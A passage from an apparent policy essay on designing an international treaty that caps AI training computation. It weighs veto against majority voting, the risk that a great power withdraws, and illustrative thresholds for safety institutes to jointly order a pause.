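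Under the 15-seat draft, a lapse would be harder to contain. Once the old limit returned, the agency could delay the American run by extending its review, or pause it if monitoring showed worrying behaviour, but China could not stop the run by itself. A cluster of 1,000 H100s, a common AI chip in 2025, would complete 10^24 operations in about 23 days at half its peak speed, so the run could be over before the council organised another vote.

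Neither version of Article III specifies whether the director-general could issue the same emergency change again on day 31. If repeats are allowed, the director-general could keep the change in force for years without the council's consent. If they aren't, a single veto or a missing quorum would end the change even if the danger had grown. One solution would be to allow a single renewal, but only after independent experts publish their evidence.

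In the US–China draft, both powers must agree to appoint or recall the director-general, so neither could alone dismiss one for lowering a limit. But when the four-year term ended, either could block a successor, as the United States did with the WTO's appeal judges. Letting the incumbent stay until the council appoints a successor would prevent a vacancy here too.

### What if the objector leaves?

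A majority can keep the lower limit, but the United States might then leave the treaty. Based on the UN Scientific Panel's figures, the limit would then cover only a quarter of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, and it would not bind the most advanced developers.

The remaining parties would have few good ways to bring the United States back. Both drafts deny AI chips to states outside the treaty, but Taiwan makes most of those chips and relies on American support for its defence. Sanctions would also hurt the countries that imposed them. Scher and colleagues envisage that members might disrupt a dangerous project by other means, and the 15-seat draft's notes mention destroying the chips of a persistent violator. Doing that to a nuclear-armed state would risk war.

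China hosts a much smaller share of computing power, so its departure would leave more under the limit, but it would probably still end the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China left, American leaders would be under strong pressure to follow before the six months were up.

Whether the majority should force a vote depends on how dangerous the old limit has become. Suppose the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 1% under the old limit, 0.5% under the lower one, and 5% if an outvoted great power leaves. If *p* is the chance that it leaves, the risk after a vote is 0.5% × (1 − *p*) + 5% × *p*, which is below 1% only if *p* is less than about 11%. But if the new training method has raised the risk under the old limit to 3%, a vote reduces the risk as long as *p* is below about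 56%.

These figures are invented, but they show why neither draft's rule is best in every case. A veto is better when the existing limit is fairly safe and the treaty would be hard to rebuild. If the existing limit no longer protects anyone, majority voting is better, because a treaty that keeps all its members but permits the dangerous run has lost most of its value.

A great power could also bluff about leaving. Council members would have to guess *p* from its behaviour, and a government that bluffed successfully once would probably try again. The veto in the US–China draft makes such threats unnecessary, but only by letting the objector block the decision. A concurrent majority would give no single state that power, provided the group of states with leading developers has more than two members.

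### Letting safety institutes order a pause

Rebecca Scholefield and two co-authors proposed a "conditional AI safety treaty" in 2025. Developers would have to undergo audits of their models, security and management if they exceeded a set amount of training computation. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. This would move the decision from diplomats to technical staff, but the institutes are government offices, so their governments could still press them to protect a national company.

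Such a network would need its own voting rule, and majority voting may not be the best one. Suppose ten institutes examine a model independently, and each has a 60% chance of noticing if the model is dangerous and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm if it is safe.

| Institutes needed to order a pause | Chance of pausing a dangerous model | Chance of pausing a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| One | Over 99.9% | 40% |
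| Three | 98.8% | 1.2% |
| Six | 63% | Almost zero |

Requiring three institutes to agree on a pause would stop nearly every dangerous model and seldom stop a safe one, while requiring a majority would miss more than a third of the dangerous ones. Letting any single institute order a pause would stop so many safe models that developers and their governments would soon resist. The best threshold depends on how reliable the tests are and how much harm a needless pause would do.

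The calculation overstates the institutes' independence. Institutes share methods and often see only what the developer shows them, so they may all miss the same danger. A government could also tell its institute to raise an alarm about a foreign rival, and three allied governments could do so together. Requiring each institute to publish its test results would make this easier to detect. The network could also require that the three institutes ordering a pause not all come from the same alliance, but that would be difficult at present because China was not among the founders of the existing network.
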